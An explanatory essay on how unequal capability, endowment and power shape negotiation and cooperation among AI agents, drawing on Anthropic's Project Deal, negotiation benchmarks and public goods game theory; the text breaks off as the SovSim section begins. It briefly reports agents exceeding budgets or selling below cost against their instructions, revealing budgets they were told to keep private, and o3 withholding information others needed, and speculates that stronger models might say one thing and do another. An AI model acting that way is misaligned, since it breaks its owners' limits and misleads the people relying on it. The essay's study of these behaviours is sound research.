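Two agents that bargain over a price both gain from reaching a deal, but they compete over how to divide the gain. Imas, Lee and Misra built an experiment around one such deal in *Agentic Interactions* (2026). The seller of a used car can trade it in for $18,000, and the buyer can get one from a dealer for $22,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their gains always total $4,000. At $19,000, the seller gains $1,000 and the buyer $3,000. If they fail to agree, neither gains anything.

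An agent that refuses every deal gets nothing, unlike a free-rider in a social dilemma. Bargainers are instead tempted to hold out for a better price and risk losing the deal. A more skilled negotiator can therefore take a larger share without shrinking the total, and the weaker side still has a reason to accept, much as extorted players in Press and Dyson's games still have a reason to cooperate.

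According to MIT Sloan (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to negotiate supplier deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that agents let a firm bargain with suppliers it couldn't afford to negotiate with individually, so both the gains and any systematic errors multiply across many contracts.

### An office market run by agents

Most experiments on negotiating agents use imaginary goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real ones, in a classified-ads market that the company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each employee got $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate, and their answers went into their agents' prompts. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and the employees couldn't step in once trading began.

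Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same employees and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to swap the goods. They learned which market was real, and that the models differed, only after answering a survey.

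Because people were assigned models at random, Opus users didn't have better things to sell or more money to spend on average. When Anthropic compared the same person's results with each model, people completed 2.07 more deals with Opus. That is a large difference, since people averaged about 5.7 deals per market (782 deals across four markets, with two people in each deal).

Better agents don't necessarily create more trade. If an Opus agent reaches a buyer before a Haiku agent does, the Haiku agent may lose the sale, and the total stays the same. The real market, which was all-Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199. There is therefore no obvious sign that the weaker agents reduced trade, although one of those three markets was also all-Opus.

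### Comparing prices for the same item

Opus agents selling to Haiku agents got $24.18 on average, while deals between two Opus agents averaged $18.63. But those deals involved different items, so the difference doesn't measure skill. Anthropic therefore compared 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through Opus and once through Haiku, and found that Opus got $3.64 more on average. In one case, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and a buyer talked it down to $35.

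The price also depends on who is buying. To separate the buyer's effect from the seller's, Anthropic used the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets. On average, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These advantages are about 13% and 12% of the mean price, $20.05. The median price was only $12, but the mean is the fairer comparison because a few expensive items can account for much of an average gain.

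Anthropic warns that these figures may overstate the effect because the agents chose whom to trade with. If Opus found keener buyers, part of its advantage came from searching rather than haggling, though its owner benefits either way. The two models may differ in behavioural tendencies as well as capability, so asking $60 for the ruby instead of $40 could reflect better judgement or just a habit of asking for more.

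A stronger model helps sellers raise prices about as much as it helps buyers lower them. If the two effects add up, two Haiku agents would settle on a price only 23 cents lower than two Opus agents would. A difference in ability changes who gets the gain from a trade, but prices should be about the same whether everyone in a market has the weaker model or everyone has the stronger one.

### Whether people noticed the difference

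After the trading, Anthropic showed the participants their results from all four markets. The participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. An average near 4 could mean that people thought the deals were fair, or that ratings of unfairness in each direction balanced out.

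Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time.

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because a split among 28 people would have had to reach 20 to 8 to be statistically significant. The result is compatible with a moderate preference for Opus. However, these participants could compare four outcomes side by side. Someone who sells a ruby through an agent in an ordinary market sees only one price and can't tell that a better agent would have got $30 more.

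The participants were paid volunteers at an AI company who traded with their colleagues. Both models came from Anthropic, so the results can't show how Claude would do against another company's agent. Anthropic also says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. A weaker model might lose much more to an opponent that tries to trick it into revealing private information.

### Instructions and the people who write them

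Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, including one who asked for lowball offers, while another wanted colleagues to think of him as nice. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which people had asked for aggressive tactics. Those people's agents were not significantly more likely to sell an item and did not pay less as buyers. Their items sold for about $6 more, but the owners had asked for about $26 more in the interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer significant.

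Imas and colleagues, by contrast, found that instructions matter a great deal. Participants wrote one strategy for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's agent, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting them. The agents then negotiated over the used car with other participants' agents. All participants had the same goal, since their bonus depended on how much of the $4,000 their two agents won.

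In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas and colleagues found that when agents negotiated over a car using prompts written by participants, the results varied at least as widely as when people negotiated themselves. Participants' personal traits explained about 17% of the variation in the agents' results, while a numerical representation of the wording of their prompts explained 63%. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency". Differences in this ability could create inequality even where everyone has the same model.

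Both findings can be true. Anthropic tested only whether asking for aggression helps, and Claude's interviews probably made the prompts more alike. The participants in the car study wrote whole strategies and had money at stake. Telling an agent when to concede, what to reveal and when to walk away may achieve much more than telling it to be tough.

Imas also reports in his slides that better models made "not much of a difference". That probably refers to how the results varied when everybody had the better model. If so, it doesn't contradict Project Deal, where the advantage came from having a better model than the other side.

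### Nine models buying and selling

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested a wider range of models on imaginary sales of real products. Both agents know the product's retail price, but only the seller knows the wholesale cost and only the buyer knows its budget. They take turns for up to 30 rounds, while GPT-4o extracts the latest price from the conversation and judges whether they have a deal. Each of nine models played both roles against all nine, including itself, over 50 products and five budgets ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

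To measure the disadvantage of using a weak agent, Zhu and colleagues compared the seven pairings below on 39 cases that all of them completed. The baseline is a pairing of two copies of DeepSeek-R1.

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail | Price compared with baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
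| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

Weak sellers lost far more than weak buyers because a seller can lose more from a bad deal. Two strong agents settle about 6% below the retail price, so a buyer that pays full retail overpays by only about 6.5%, while a seller can lose its entire margin. The larger losses therefore don't show that selling takes more skill.

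Zhu and colleagues report that the seller's profit falls by 7% to 14%, but these figures measure the fall in the sale price, and the fall in profit is larger. If a product costs the seller 70% of its retail price, cutting the sale price from 94% to 83% of retail reduces the profit from 24% to 13% of retail, or by nearly half.

Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family also got better prices in both roles, so differences between vendors are less likely to explain the whole pattern. But the models in these tests are old, and GPT-3.5 was already well behind the others in 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to the gap between two current models.

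An agent that holds out for a better price can also lose the deal and any gain from it. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall, but it closed fewer deals than average as a seller. GPT-4o-mini made the most profit per sale but lost many sales. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 balanced price and deal completion better and earned the highest total profits, 13.3 and 12 times as much as GPT-3.5. The comparison of 39 completed cases doesn't measure the gains lost when deals fail, since every pairing in it reached a deal.

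### Losses other than a worse price

Some agents accepted deals that their instructions prohibited. The next table shows how often each model bought above its budget or sold below cost.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
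| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The weakest models were the worst at keeping to their budgets, but among the rest, ability was a poor predictor of how well a model did so. GPT-4o-mini kept to its budget much better than o3, though o3 negotiated better prices. Most of the failures happened when the buyer's budget was low. If the budget is below the seller's cost, no deal can satisfy both sides' limits, and the right decision is to walk away. When agents are too keen to agree, one of their owners takes a loss that walking away would have avoided.

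Weak buyers, especially Qwen2.5-7B, kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its final offer, until the 30 rounds ran out without a deal. This wastes the owner's time and computing power.

Many buyers with plenty of money revealed their budget when the seller asked, although their instructions told them not to unless necessary. The seller then based its offer on that figure, and some buyers paid more than the listed price. DeepSeek's models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way. Even a strong model may reveal its budget. In Project Deal, one Opus agent announced in its first post that it had up to $100 for a bicycle, but it paid only $65 for one listed at about $75.

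Buyers with high budgets also got smaller discounts, by as much as nine percentage points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents bargain less hard when they have more money. But some of the difference may come from the budget limit itself, because a buyer with a low budget can only accept a large discount. Either way, an owner might do better by giving the agent a spending limit below the true one.

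### How agents could widen or narrow inequality

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, offer a framework for thinking about what such gaps would do to a society. They distinguish three dimensions:

- Availability is whether a person can get an agent and use it, which depends on price, language and skills as well as on whether anyone offers it.
- Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition.
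- Quantity is the number of agents that a person can run at once.

Project Deal tested only quality, because each person had exactly one agent. Sharp and colleagues define quality to include disposition as well as capability. They note that the best disposition depends on the task, since aggression may help in a negotiation but do harm in customer service.

Several weaker agents working in parallel may outperform one stronger agent, particularly if they use different models or tools. If the agents are very similar, the benefit of adding more falls quickly. A large company could still have both more and better agents than its customers.

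The argument that gaps will widen is mostly economic. Better models usually cost more to run, so people who can afford a premium service get better planning and more reliable results. Companies with a lot of data can also build better agents, which attract more users and generate still more data.

But Sharp and colleagues argue that agents could narrow gaps too. Cheap agents could compare prices, spot deceptive offers and negotiate for people who never had anyone to do this for them. They could also fill in forms for public benefits, a burden that falls hardest on people with low incomes, or let a small company do work that used to need many employees. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, likewise expect agents to give ordinary users help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and assistants. Shahidi, Rusak and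 colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, add that agents make it cheaper to search for partners and write contracts, but may also cause congestion and make prices harder to compare.

Some evidence for this levelling effect comes from workplaces, where AI tools have raised the productivity of less experienced staff. Sharp and colleagues caution that these staff were using the tools themselves, and that the effect may not last once agents take over whole tasks.

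Agents can also help everyone while making their outcomes less equal. Suppose two people would each have paid a dealer $22,000 for a car. A weak agent gets one of them a car for $20,500, and a stronger, more expensive agent gets the other person one for $19,000. Both save money, but one now pays $1,500 more than the other. Project Deal and Zhu et al. measured only the difference between stronger and weaker agents. Neither compared people who had a weak agent with people who had none, so they can't show whether a weak agent is better than nothing.

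### Giving everyone a basic agent

Sharp and colleagues discuss a proposal called "universal basic agency", which treats access to an agent as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever their aims in life and are entitled to as a matter of justice. A government could offer a public agent or subsidise private ones. Sharp and colleagues leave open which would work better, and warn that relying on a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition.

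The negotiation experiments suggest that a weak basic agent could leave some users worse off than no agent at all. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, went over its budget in nearly 12% of cases. A public service would therefore need to test whether its agent keeps to a budget, protects private information and walks away from bad deals. Overspending is one of the easiest failures to fix, because ordinary software can block any payment above the limit without relying on the model's judgement.

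Preventing blunders wouldn't give everyone an equal share of the gains. In the mixed markets of Project Deal, everyone was represented by Haiku or a stronger model, and Haiku's users still got worse prices. Giving everyone the same model wouldn't be enough either, if the results on machine fluency hold up. A public agent could reduce that problem by interviewing its users, as Claude did in Project Deal, instead of expecting them to write a strategy.

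An agent also has to be loyal to its user and able to reach the market. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy distinguishes "bowling-shoe" agents, which customers borrow from the business like shoes at a bowling alley, from agents that customers bring themselves. A shop that supplies the buyer's agent has a conflict of interest, but a shop may refuse to deal with agents it doesn't control. Pattison and colleagues describe how platforms, including Amazon and WhatsApp, restrict automated access in their terms of service, and how existing laws let them block even agents acting for legitimate users. A free public agent would be of little use if the main shops blocked it.

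### Matching agents of similar ability

Another remedy would be to pair agents of similar ability or to give both sides the same agent. Project Deal shows why this might help even the people who can afford better agents. Suppose upgrading from Haiku to Opus costs $1 per deal. The table shows how much each side gains or loses compared with a deal between two Haiku agents, based on Anthropic's two price effects.

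| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Seller | Buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku | Haiku | 0 | 0 |
| Opus | Haiku | +$1.68 | −$2.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | −$2.45 | +$1.45 |
| Opus | Opus | −$0.77 | −$1.23 |

The choice to upgrade from Haiku to Opus is a prisoner's dilemma in which upgrading is defection. If both sides upgrade, each pays for the better model but the price they agree on hardly changes, so both would gain from a contract to stay with Haiku. This calculation leaves out the extra deals that Opus completed. If those deals were new trade rather than sales taken from Haiku users, upgrading could be worthwhile for everyone.

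Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, point out that choosing an agent is a strategic decision, because an agent's performance depends on which agents others choose. They argue for mediating that choice rather than leaving each party to make it alone.

Matching agents by ability is a drawback if it limits who can trade with whom. If Anthropic had let Opus agents deal only with Opus agents and Haiku agents only with Haiku agents, an even split of the 69 participants would have ruled out about half of all possible pairs. Someone looking for a bicycle might have been unable to deal with the one person who had a suitable one. Supplying both sides with the same agent avoids this problem, but it requires the stronger party to give up its own agent. A large retailer has little reason to do that for its customers. Sharp and colleagues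 also warn that legal caps on what agents may do could hold back innovation.

It is also unclear on what basis a platform should match agents. General ability doesn't predict whether an agent will reveal its budget or hold out until it loses the sale, so two models with the same benchmark score could be badly mismatched. A platform would have to test agents in negotiations, as both buyer and seller, and repeat the tests whenever a model or its prompt changed.

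Even agents with the same ability and tendencies may not divide the gain equally. In the negotiation between the two copies of DeepSeek-R1, only the seller had access to the product's cost. They settled 6% below the retail price, and a buyer with that information might have negotiated a larger discount.

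## Models of unequal endowments, productivity and social ties

When two copies of DeepSeek-R1 bargained, the rules gave the seller information that the buyer lacked. Rules can also give agents unequal amounts of money, make one agent's contributions worth more than another's, or connect some agents to more partners than others. Evolutionary game theorists have studied how such inequalities affect cooperation, using equations, simulations and experiments on people. They found that inequality sometimes destroys cooperation and sometimes supports it, depending largely on whether the richest player's contributions are also worth the most.

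### When the threat of losing cooperation is enough

*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies a repeated public goods game with n players who differ in endowment and productivity. Player i receives an endowment eᵢ every round, and each unit it contributes becomes rᵢ units in the pot, which all players share equally. The player's productivity rᵢ lies between 1 and n, like the multiplier in any public goods game.

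In the strategy game theorists call Grim, everyone contributes everything until someone holds back, and then the others stop contributing permanently. After each round, another follows with probability δ, so a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

A player who stops contributing saves eᵢ in every round, including the current one. It also gives up its own share of what it used to put in, rᵢeᵢ/n, in every round. From the next round on, it loses its share of the others' contributions too. Over the whole match, contributing is at least as good as stopping if

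rᵢeᵢ/n × 1/(1 − δ) + (Σ rⱼeⱼ)/n × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ eᵢ × 1/(1 − δ)

where the sum runs over all the other players. Multiplying by 1 − δ gives the condition that Hauser and colleagues use:

rᵢeᵢ/n + δ(Σ rⱼeⱼ)/n ≥ eᵢ

The condition has to hold for every player with a positive endowment. Hauser and colleagues prove that if Grim can't sustain full contribution, no other strategy can sustain it using threats that players would have reason to carry out.

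The table applies the condition to two players who have 1 unit between them, with a 90% chance of another round. The richer player is always more tempted to stop, so the table shows only that player's calculation.

| Richer player's endowment | Productivity (richer, poorer) | Left side of the condition | Full contribution possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (equal) | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.760 | Yes |
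| 0.8 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.784 | No |
| 0.8 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.877 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 1.3, 1.9 | 0.691 | No |

In the second row, the richer player loses 0.16 per round by contributing, since it gets back only 0.64 of its 0.8. Its partner can punish it by withholding 0.16, but the punishment starts a round later and there might not be another round, so it is worth only 0.144.

The richer player gains from full cooperation only if its share of a full pot is larger than what it owns. Both players receive the same share. In the second row that share is 0.8, which the richer player could have kept by not contributing, so it gains nothing from full cooperation however long the match lasts. In the third row the share rises to 0.89, because the more productive player contributes most of the money. In the last row it falls to 0.71, and the richer player would be better off if nobody contributed.

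With δ at 0.9, full cooperation is possible as long as the richer player holds no more than 78% of the money when both are equally productive, 92% when the richer player is more productive, and 71% when it is less productive. Above these limits, partial cooperation is still possible. If the richer player holds 0.8 of the money, a partner who contributes everything can give it a reason to contribute up to 0.72 when both are equally productive, but only about 0.49 when the richer player is less productive.

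### When an unequal split makes cooperation easier

If all players are equally productive, an equal split of the money always makes full contribution easiest to sustain, but Hauser and colleagues show that this no longer holds when productivity differs.

With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the more productive player loses 0.05 for each unit it contributes, while the other loses 0.35. If they split the money equally, the less productive player is therefore more likely to stop contributing. Giving that player a smaller share reduces what it can gain by holding back and increases what its partner can withhold in return. The best split gives the more productive player about 69% of the money. Full contribution then requires at least a 17% chance of another round, compared with 37% under an equal split.

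Less productive players can earn more when some of their money is given to more productive ones. In one of Hauser and colleagues' examples, three players have productivities of 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1, and the chance of another round is 50%. With equal endowments and full contribution, each earns 0.61. If the most productive player gets four-fifths of the money, the second gets one-fifth and the third gets nothing, full contribution is still possible and each earns 0.87. But the third player then depends entirely on the equal sharing of the pot, and because it has no contributions to withhold, it could do nothing if the others decided to share the pot differently.

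The result also depends on the kind of inequality. When players are equally productive but benefit unequally from the pot, an uneven split of the money can again make full contribution possible, but it may leave someone worse off. In a second three-player example, the player who benefits least would get 0.15 under the split that makes full contribution possible, less than the third of the money it would keep if endowments were equal and nobody contributed.

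### The experiment with people

Hauser and colleagues tested the two-player game on 436 people recruited online, and 203 pairs finished. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, after which every round had a 50% chance of being the last. The players knew each other's endowment and productivity. The surplus is how much the pair's earnings exceeded the 100 tokens they started each round with.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Each earns if both give all | Share contributed | Surplus |
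| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 80 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 80 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivity | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 80 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Aligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 87.5 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| Misaligned inequality | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | 72.5 | 45.5% | 23.1% |

Contributions were lowest in the misaligned treatment because the richer player would get 72.5 tokens if both players contributed everything (fourth column) but could keep 75 by contributing nothing.

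With unequal endowments and equal productivity, the richer player gains 5 tokens a round from full cooperation. The threat of Grim could sustain that cooperation if the match were long enough, but contributions were low there too. Part of the explanation may be that under Grim a single mistake ends cooperation for good. In Hauser and colleagues' simulations, where players sometimes make mistakes, a milder strategy called win-stay lose-shift takes over. After one player holds back, both contribute nothing for a round and then resume contributing. A player with 75 tokens saves 15 by holding back and loses only 5 in the round of punishment, so win-stay lose-shift doesn't deter that player from holding back.

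Aligned inequality produced the largest surplus, as the theory predicts. But people contributed almost the same share of their tokens as they did with equal endowments (73.5% against 72.8%), so the extra surplus came from giving more tokens to the person with the higher multiplier. The experiment supports the claim that aligned inequality makes the average contributed token produce more. It provides no evidence that people cooperate more readily when they are unequal in this way, perhaps because playing 20 or more rounds had already made cooperation easy to sustain.

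The less productive people earned almost as much with an endowment of 25 as with 50, averaging 70.8 tokens a round compared with 72.2. Their richer partners averaged 84.2.

People also seem to have followed different ideas of a fair contribution. In the aligned treatment, both players gave about 73% of what they had, so the richer one gave three times as many tokens. In the misaligned treatment, the poorer player gave 63% and the richer one 40%. In 12.4% of the misaligned rounds, both gave the same amount, 25 tokens, which was everything the poorer player had and a third of what the richer one had.

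An earlier experiment by van Gerwen and colleagues found that it made no difference whether people with higher or lower endowments received training that raised the value of contributions. Hauser and colleagues point out that those groups knew they would play only six rounds, and that the instructions presented the training as a gift from an employer. Either could explain why the two studies' results differ, but nobody has varied them one at a time to test this.

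### Players with more ties than others

Players can also differ in how many groups they belong to. *How a simple mathematic formula is starting to explain the bizarre prevalence* (2008) describes a model by Santos, Santos and Pacheco in which players differ in "popularity". Each player in a network hosts a public goods game for itself and its neighbours and also plays in every game a neighbour hosts, so a player with k ties plays k + 1 games. Occasionally, players copy neighbours who earn more. In the networks of most interest, which physicists call scale-free, most players have a few ties and a small number of hubs have a great many.

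The amount that a hub (an agent with many ties) contributes when it cooperates matters a lot. The review *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013) distinguishes two rules. Under the first, a cooperator contributes a fixed amount to every game it plays, so a hub contributes far more than anyone else. Under the second, a cooperator divides a fixed total among its games, so all cooperators contribute the same amount overall.

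A small example shows the difference. One hub has nine neighbours, none of whom has any other tie. The multiplier is 1.6, and the hub and four of its neighbours cooperate. These are their earnings after one round of all ten games:

| Player | Cost of 1 per game | Cost of 1 in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperating hub | 1.20 | 1.66 |
| Cooperating neighbour | 0.40 | −0.18 |
| Defecting neighbour | 1.60 | 0.42 |

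If cooperation costs 1 per game, a hub that cooperates in 10 games pays 10 and earns less than its defecting neighbours, so it may well copy them. If cooperation costs 1 in total, the hub earns more than any of its neighbours. They then copy it and cooperate, which raises its earnings further.

A hub that defected under the second rule would earn even more at first, 1.92. But its neighbours would copy that as well, and once they had all stopped contributing, the hub would earn nothing. Imitation therefore favours hubs that cooperate, because their neighbours copy them and contribute too.

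According to the 2013 review, unequal networks promoted cooperation in Santos and colleagues' simulations, particularly under the fixed total cost. Cooperators could take over a whole unequal network under conditions in which no cooperation appeared on a regular one, where everyone has the same number of ties. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos, 2009) explains that the network changes the game that the population as a whole plays. Defecting is still the better choice for the individual in each encounter, but across the network cooperation becomes a matter of coordination and does well once enough individuals cooperate.

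The finding that inequality in ties fosters cooperation does not hold in every model. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) separates goods by whether the costs and the benefits are fixed or grow with the number of recipients. These differences only rescale the payoffs when all players have the same number of ties, but they matter when some players have more ties than others. In the original model, players with more ties also host larger groups, so number of ties and group size rise together. *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities* (2011) kept all groups the same size while varying how many each player joined, and found that inequality in ties didn't always foster cooperation.

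Either rule could apply to software agents. An agent that writes one report and posts it to every group it belongs to does the work once, but an agent that has to answer each request separately does more work with each request, so being well connected makes cooperation more work.

### Unequal wealth and a shared threshold

In the games described so far, every extra unit contributed does some good. In the climate game, contributions are useless unless the group reaches its target, and inequality causes a different problem.

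Huynh and colleagues gave language models a version in which six players with 40 units each had to reach a total of 120. Suppose instead that three players have 60 units and three have 20, and that the risk of catastrophe is 90%. Each of the first three rules below reaches the target exactly.

| Rule | Each rich player keeps | Each poor player keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone gives 20 units | 40 | 0 |
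| Everyone gives half | 30 | 10 |
| The rich give 40, the poor nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Nobody gives (average outcome) | 6 | 2 |

When all six players have 40 units, each contributes 20 whether the rule is equal contributions, equal proportions or equal final wealth. When wealth is unequal, the three rules require different contributions. Equal contributions leave poor players worse off than if nobody gave. All six players prefer either of the other two rules to missing the target, but the rich favor equal proportions and the poor favor equal final wealth. The group can miss the target because each side waits for the other to accept its rule.

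In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) ran a game in which people with unequal amounts of money contributed one after another towards a fixed sum. Players knew that if their group fell short, they had a 50% chance of losing whatever they had left. Inequality made groups less likely to reach the target, and communication made them much more likely to reach it. In successful groups, rich players tended to signal early that they were willing to redistribute, and the inequality mostly disappeared by the end.

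This fits the idea that players disagree over which contribution rule to follow, since a rich player who says early that it will contribute more settles which rule the group is using. It doesn't prove that idea, because groups with generous rich members would probably have done better even without communicating.

Later work gives reasons to be careful about both findings. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, another experiment on people, messages about how players felt and what they expected improved results, mainly by keeping cooperative players from giving up when the group fell behind. Committed free-riders ignored the messages. The title of *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* suggests that a group may share the burden unfairly when its members start with unequal resources. Hauser and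 colleagues review a model by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which inequality could promote cooperation, but only when rich and poor players imitated one another.

### What carries over to language models

Productivity in these models corresponds most closely to an agent's capability, and endowment to its computing budget. When several agents work on a shared project, an hour of computing time probably yields more if a stronger agent uses it, just as a token yields more if a player with a higher multiplier contributes it. Hauser and colleagues' result suggests giving the stronger agent the larger budget, while leaving the weaker one enough that withdrawing its contribution would harm the other. This advice matters only when the agents serve different owners, because a single owner that can assign the work doesn't need to deter its agents from free-riding.

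The comparison soon fails, though, because productivity only multiplies what a player contributes, while capability also affects how an agent decides. A stronger model may see that the last round is coming, find a loophole or announce one thing and do another. Hauser and colleagues' equations include none of this. In their model, all players know the rules, see the true contributions and understand the future equally well. In Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing task, o3 could have been among the most productive agents in the group, but it withheld information the others needed.

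The condition for full contribution also assumes that partners retaliate. If the other players keep giving whatever happens, the term with δ drops out, and a selfish player should stop contributing regardless of endowments. Some language models, such as Teo's small models and Qwen in the climate game, behave much like this selfish player. Others, such as Grok, contribute even when they have nothing to gain. A model's behavioural profile may therefore predict free-riding better than the condition, which identifies only who has a reason to free-ride.

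The same caution applies to Tavoni and colleagues' result on communication. When people promise early to pay more, others usually believe them to some extent, and keeping the promise costs them money. Language models may be less reliable, as the GPT agents were in the Diner's Dilemma, so a rich agent's offer to redistribute might be worth very little.

The experimental design may be the most useful thing to carry over to language-model agents. Researchers could give copies of one model different endowments or productivities, much as the SovSim simulation gives them unequal power.

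### A sudden end to cooperation as valuations diverge

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, varied one inequality of this kind. Their agents all ran on Google's Gemini Pro, each in its own session. They played two repeated games, one of which was a contest for a fixed capacity, a close relative of congestion games. The result on inequality comes from the other, a Cournot game, in which each agent chooses a quantity and everyone's price rises with the total:

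payoff = own quantity × (own valuation − total quantity)

If both agents value a unit at 15 and play selfishly, each chooses 5 and earns 25. If both cut back to 3.75, each earns 28.1. But if only one cuts back to 3.75, the other can earn 31.6 by choosing 5.6, which leaves the agent that cut back with 21.1. The game is therefore a social dilemma in which agents cooperate by choosing a smaller number.

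In one ten-round match between equal agents, both started with a quantity of 5. One dropped to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. When the experimenters made one agent take more, the other raised its quantity to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first made amends. In another match, an agent began to take more in the ninth round and played purely for itself in the last. Unlike Teo's agents, these retaliated and looked ahead.

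The agents also had help from their prompts. Gemini agents played selfishly when told to maximise only the current round's payoff. When told to maximise their total over many rounds, they changed their choices slowly, and what they did depended on where they started. The cooperative prompt that Yao and colleagues print for the capacity game nearly gives the agent a strategy, since it explains that lower bids benefit everyone and suggests signalling, matching and punishing.

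Yao and colleagues then widened the gap between the two agents' valuations. The agents kept choosing similar quantities while the gap was small, but when it became large they switched abruptly to each doing what was best for itself.

Yao and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how much an agent will sacrifice for fairness. They find that the agents mention fairness in their written reasoning, and their model includes a penalty for choosing a quantity far from the other agent's. An agent drops the penalty once matching its opponent would lose it more payoff than it will tolerate. In the Cournot game, that loss rises steeply with the agent's valuation. If the opponent chooses 3.75, an agent with a valuation of 15 loses 3.5 by matching it, and an agent with a valuation of 20 loses 19.1. A fixed tolerance for such losses would produce an abrupt switch.

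But the payoffs alone might explain much of it. Suppose one agent values a unit at 15 and the other at 12.

| Outcome | Quantities | Stronger valuation earns | Weaker valuation earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both play selfishly | 6 and 3 | 36.0 | 9.0 |
| Equal restraint | 3.75 each | 28.1 | 16.9 |
| Proportional restraint | 5 and 2.5 | 37.5 | 11.3 |

Once one agent's valuation is about 6% lower than the other's, equal quantities no longer benefit both agents, because the agent with the higher valuation earns more when both play selfishly than it could at any equal quantity. An agent that stops matching at that point may be doing so because the arrangement no longer benefits it, rather than because it has run out of tolerance for unfairness.

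Cooperation is still possible in the last row, where each agent cuts its selfish quantity by a sixth and both gain. That requires them to match each other proportionally, as the people in Hauser and colleagues' aligned treatment mostly did. Such an arrangement was hard for the Gemini agents to find because they didn't know each other's valuations. In their reasoning, each assumed the other's valuation was the same as its own, and an agent that believes this will see a partner's larger quantity as greed.

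The evidence for a sudden transition is thin. Yao and colleagues don't report the gap at which it happened or the number of runs behind it. They calculate two parameters, one for concern about the others' payoffs and one for matching, from a single equation per agent and round, so they had to assume a value for one to calculate the other. And since every agent ran on the same model, the experiment tests only unequal positions. Telling both agents the true valuations would be an easy way to find out whether cooperation ended because they wouldn't accept unequal quantities or because they had no way to work out which quantities to propose.

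## Unequal power among copies of one model

The two Gemini agents in the Cournot game valued the good differently, but the rules gave them the same choices. Rules can also let one agent move last, take more than the others or control what they know. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) uses a simulation called SovSim to study how such power affects a shared resource. Every agent in a SovSim group runs on the same model, so a consistent difference between the powerful agent and the rest comes from its role and the prompt that describes it.

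### Citizens, bosses and kings

Borah adapted the game from one that Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, had people play. Four agents share a pool of $120. Each round they take money out in multiples of $3, normally up to $30 each, and an agent's payoff is

payoff = own extraction ÷ 3 + money left in the pool ÷ 4

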